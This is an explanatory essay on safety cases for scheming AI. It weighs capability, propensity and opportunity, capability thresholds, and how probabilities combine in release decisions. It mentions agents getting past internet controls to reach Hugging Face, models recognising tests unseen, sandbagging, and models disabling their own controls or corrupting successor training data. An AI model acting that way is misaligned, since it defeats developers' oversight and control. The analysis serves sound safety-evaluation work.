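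A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm in a particular setting. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues outlined how developers could make one about scheming, which they define as the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend. They split the probability of an unacceptable outcome into three factors:

Pr(can scheme) × Pr(will scheme | can scheme) × Pr(unacceptable outcome | will scheme)

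They use the formula to organise the reasoning because they think any numbers developers could put into it today would very likely be miscalibrated. In each argument, they try to make one factor small.

| Argument | What the developer tries to show | Condition it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming inability | The model lacks the awareness and reasoning that scheming requires | Capability |
| Harm inability | The model could not cause the outcome even if nobody tried to stop it | Capability |
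| Harm control | Safeguards would prevent the outcome even if the model tried to defeat them | Opportunity |
| Alignment | The model is unlikely to scheme even if it can | Propensity |

Inability was the easiest argument to make for early models, but it has become harder. Balesni and colleagues wrote that the leading systems were on the verge of the reasoning needed for scheming, but only in a form that was easy to oversee with dedicated effort. By 2026 some models could recognise tests without saying so. Developers and evaluators still make narrower versions of the argument. Anthropic's claim that its models lack strong covert capabilities is a scheming inability argument. METR's finding that agents could not make a rogue deployment highly robust is a harm inability argument about the more severe form of rogue deployment. Both rely on capability tests, and therefore on the models not sandbagging.

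Developers make a trustworthiness argument when they claim that a system would not do the harm even if it could. Balesni and colleagues call this alignment and use it only to support other arguments, because they consider the science too immature for it to be the main one. They sketch two ways to make it. Researchers might develop ways to look inside a model and see whether it is trying to tell staged scenarios from real opportunities. Or they might identify features of training that have led to scheming before and show that these are absent. Yet Anthropic's February 2026 report opened with evidence about propensity, and METR found that evidence weak.

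In the running example, the probability of propensity was still 6.3% (an invented figure) after a clean result in the staged scene. An evaluator relying on propensity alone therefore could not show that the agent was under a 5% limit, although the probability of danger was only 1.7%.

Restricted access can give a tighter limit on the probability of danger, because an evaluator can inspect access directly. In the running example, one inspection that found no open route lowered the probability of opportunity from 40% to 6.4%. A second inspection of the same quality, by someone who makes different mistakes, would lower it to 0.7%, which would then be the upper limit on the probability of danger. These figures assume that an inspector overlooks an open route 10% of the time, but a more skilled agent can use routes that an inspector would not recognise as routes. For example, OpenAI's agents got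 past controls meant to keep them off the internet and reached Hugging Face.

For that reason, Balesni and colleagues want developers to test safeguards extensively with people who try to defeat them as a hostile model would. These tests measure how well the safeguards work against a model that has the propensity, so the developer needs no evidence that its own model lacks it. But the result is reassuring only if the testers are at least as good at defeating the safeguards as the model is.

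### Capability thresholds

Many developers' safety frameworks use a simplified version of the inability argument. They set a threshold for a dangerous skill, such as hacking, and require stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. Below the threshold, the developer relies on the model's lack of capability and need not examine the other conditions. At the threshold, the developer assumes for planning purposes that someone will try to cause the harm and will have the opportunity, which makes the probability of danger equal to the probability of capability.

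Assuming that propensity and opportunity are present is cautious, because the true probability of danger can never be higher than the probability of capability. It is also realistic for misuse of a public product, since among millions of users somebody will probably try. But when the leading models all pass the capability threshold, the upper limit on danger is 100% for every one of them, whether a model is well guarded and likely to refuse or freely available and likely to comply. The developer then needs another argument that the model is safe, and the threshold doesn't help in judging whether that argument is good enough.

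A developer can add a higher threshold, and the missing capability is informative again until a model reaches it. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cyber capability as a precaution, its first launch in that category. On 7 August, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the next level, "Critical". OpenAI named Astra its first model at that level on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, so the higher threshold had been useful for about seven months. "Cannot rule out" requires less evidence than "probably has", so a developer that acts on it also treats doubt about capability as if the capability were present.

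Because Astra's capability was no longer in doubt, OpenAI had to rely on the other two conditions, propensity and opportunity. Axios reported that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers access to Astra's full cyber capabilities. The Free Press Journal reported that the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

These limits reduce different parts of the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one user in 100,000 would ask the model for help with a serious attack. Among a million users, at least one almost certainly would. Among 200 testers, the chance that any would is 0.2%, so the probability of danger through this route is at most 0.2%, however skilled the model is. An outsider might also steal a tester's account. If the chance of that is 1%, the upper bound rises to about 1.2%.

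For the public version, attempts are nearly certain and safety depends on the refusals. If ten users try and each has an independent 10% chance of getting past the refusals, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. To bring that below 5%, OpenAI would have to cut each user's chance to about 0.5%. Some users who got past the refusals would still fail to carry out the attack, but OpenAI could not count on that for a model with Critical capability.

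Neither measure addresses what the model might do unasked inside OpenAI. Balesni and colleagues stress that scheming can cause harm before public release, for instance if a model disables its own controls or corrupts its successor's training data. The Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing. When OpenAI flagged the possible Critical level in August, it also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls, which limited opportunity inside the company.

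### The errors of the two rules

Suppose a company will not release an agent with more than a 5% chance of danger. It could apply the limit to each condition, releasing the agent only if at least one has a probability of 5% or less. Or it could apply the limit to the product of the three probabilities, assuming the conditions are independent. If each condition has a probability of 30%, the company would withhold the agent under the first rule but release it under the second, because the product is 2.7%.

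The right decision depends on how the conditions are related. All the numbers in the table are invented, and the third column gives the correct probability of danger.

| Capability, propensity, opportunity | How they are related | Danger | Limit on each condition | Limit on the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | Independent | 2.7% | Withhold (wrong) | Release (right) |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | Propensity is 0.6 given capability, and opportunity 0.6 given both | 10.8% | Withhold (right) | Release (wrong) |
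| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | The company cuts off nearly every agent with both skill and tendency | 2% | Withhold (wrong) | Withhold (wrong) |
| 0.04, 0.9, 0.9 | Every capable agent has the other two | 4% | Release (right) | Release (right) |

If the three probabilities are correct, a company that applies the limit to each condition never releases an agent whose risk is above the limit. Its only possible mistake is withholding an agent that was safe enough. If it instead applies the limit to the product of the probabilities, it can make either mistake.

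The more dangerous mistake is to multiply probabilities as if the events were independent, and the criminal courts have an infamous example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) describes the British trial of Sally Clark, whose two baby sons died in 1996 and 1998. A paediatrician testified that the chance of a sudden infant death in a family like hers was 1 in 8,543, and squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two. But genes or surroundings may make such deaths more likely in some families. If the chance of a second death after a first were 1 in 100, an invented figure, the chance of both would be about 1 in 854,000, which is 85 times as high. The jury convicted Clark, and the courts overturned the conviction on appeal. A company makes the same mistake if it has two of the same safeguard and squares the failure rate of one to get the chance that both fail, and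 its agent then looks much safer than it is.

Multiplying the probabilities of the parts as if they were independent also risks the multiple-stage fallacy, since a company could get under any limit by listing enough steps. If each condition has its own limit, adding steps helps only if one of them really is improbable.

The right limit also depends on how bad each mistake is. A 5% limit makes sense if releasing a dangerous agent is 19 times as bad as withholding a harmless one, because the expected losses are then equal at 5%. Suppose the evaluator puts each condition at 0.3 but is unsure whether they are independent, which makes the probability of danger 2.7%, or related as in the second row of the table, which makes it 10.8%. Her overall probability of danger is the average of the two, weighted by how likely she thinks each case is. It reaches 5% when she puts the chance that the conditions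 are related at 28%. If she thinks a relationship is less likely than that, she should release the agent, although a limit on each condition would make her withhold it.

The limit on each condition has its own weakness, because the evaluator picks the lowest of several uncertain estimates. Suppose a thorough investigation would put each condition at 10%, but quick estimates come out at 3%, 10% or 30% equally often. About 70% of the time, at least one of the three estimates will be 3%, and an evaluator who relies on it will claim a limit of 3% when the right one is 10%. She can guard against this by choosing in advance which condition the safety argument will rest on, or by testing the lowest one again before relying on it.

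The rules give different results for the agent that the company wanted to put in charge of its storage. After a low capability score and a clean result in the staged scene, the least probable condition was propensity, at 7.6%. The product of the separate probabilities was 0.9%, but the correct probability of danger, from the table of eight combinations, was 3.7%. With a 5% limit, the evaluator would withhold the agent if she looked only at the least probable condition, and she would need the full calculation to justify releasing it. With a 2% limit, she would release it if she relied on the product, although the probability of danger was almost twice the limit.
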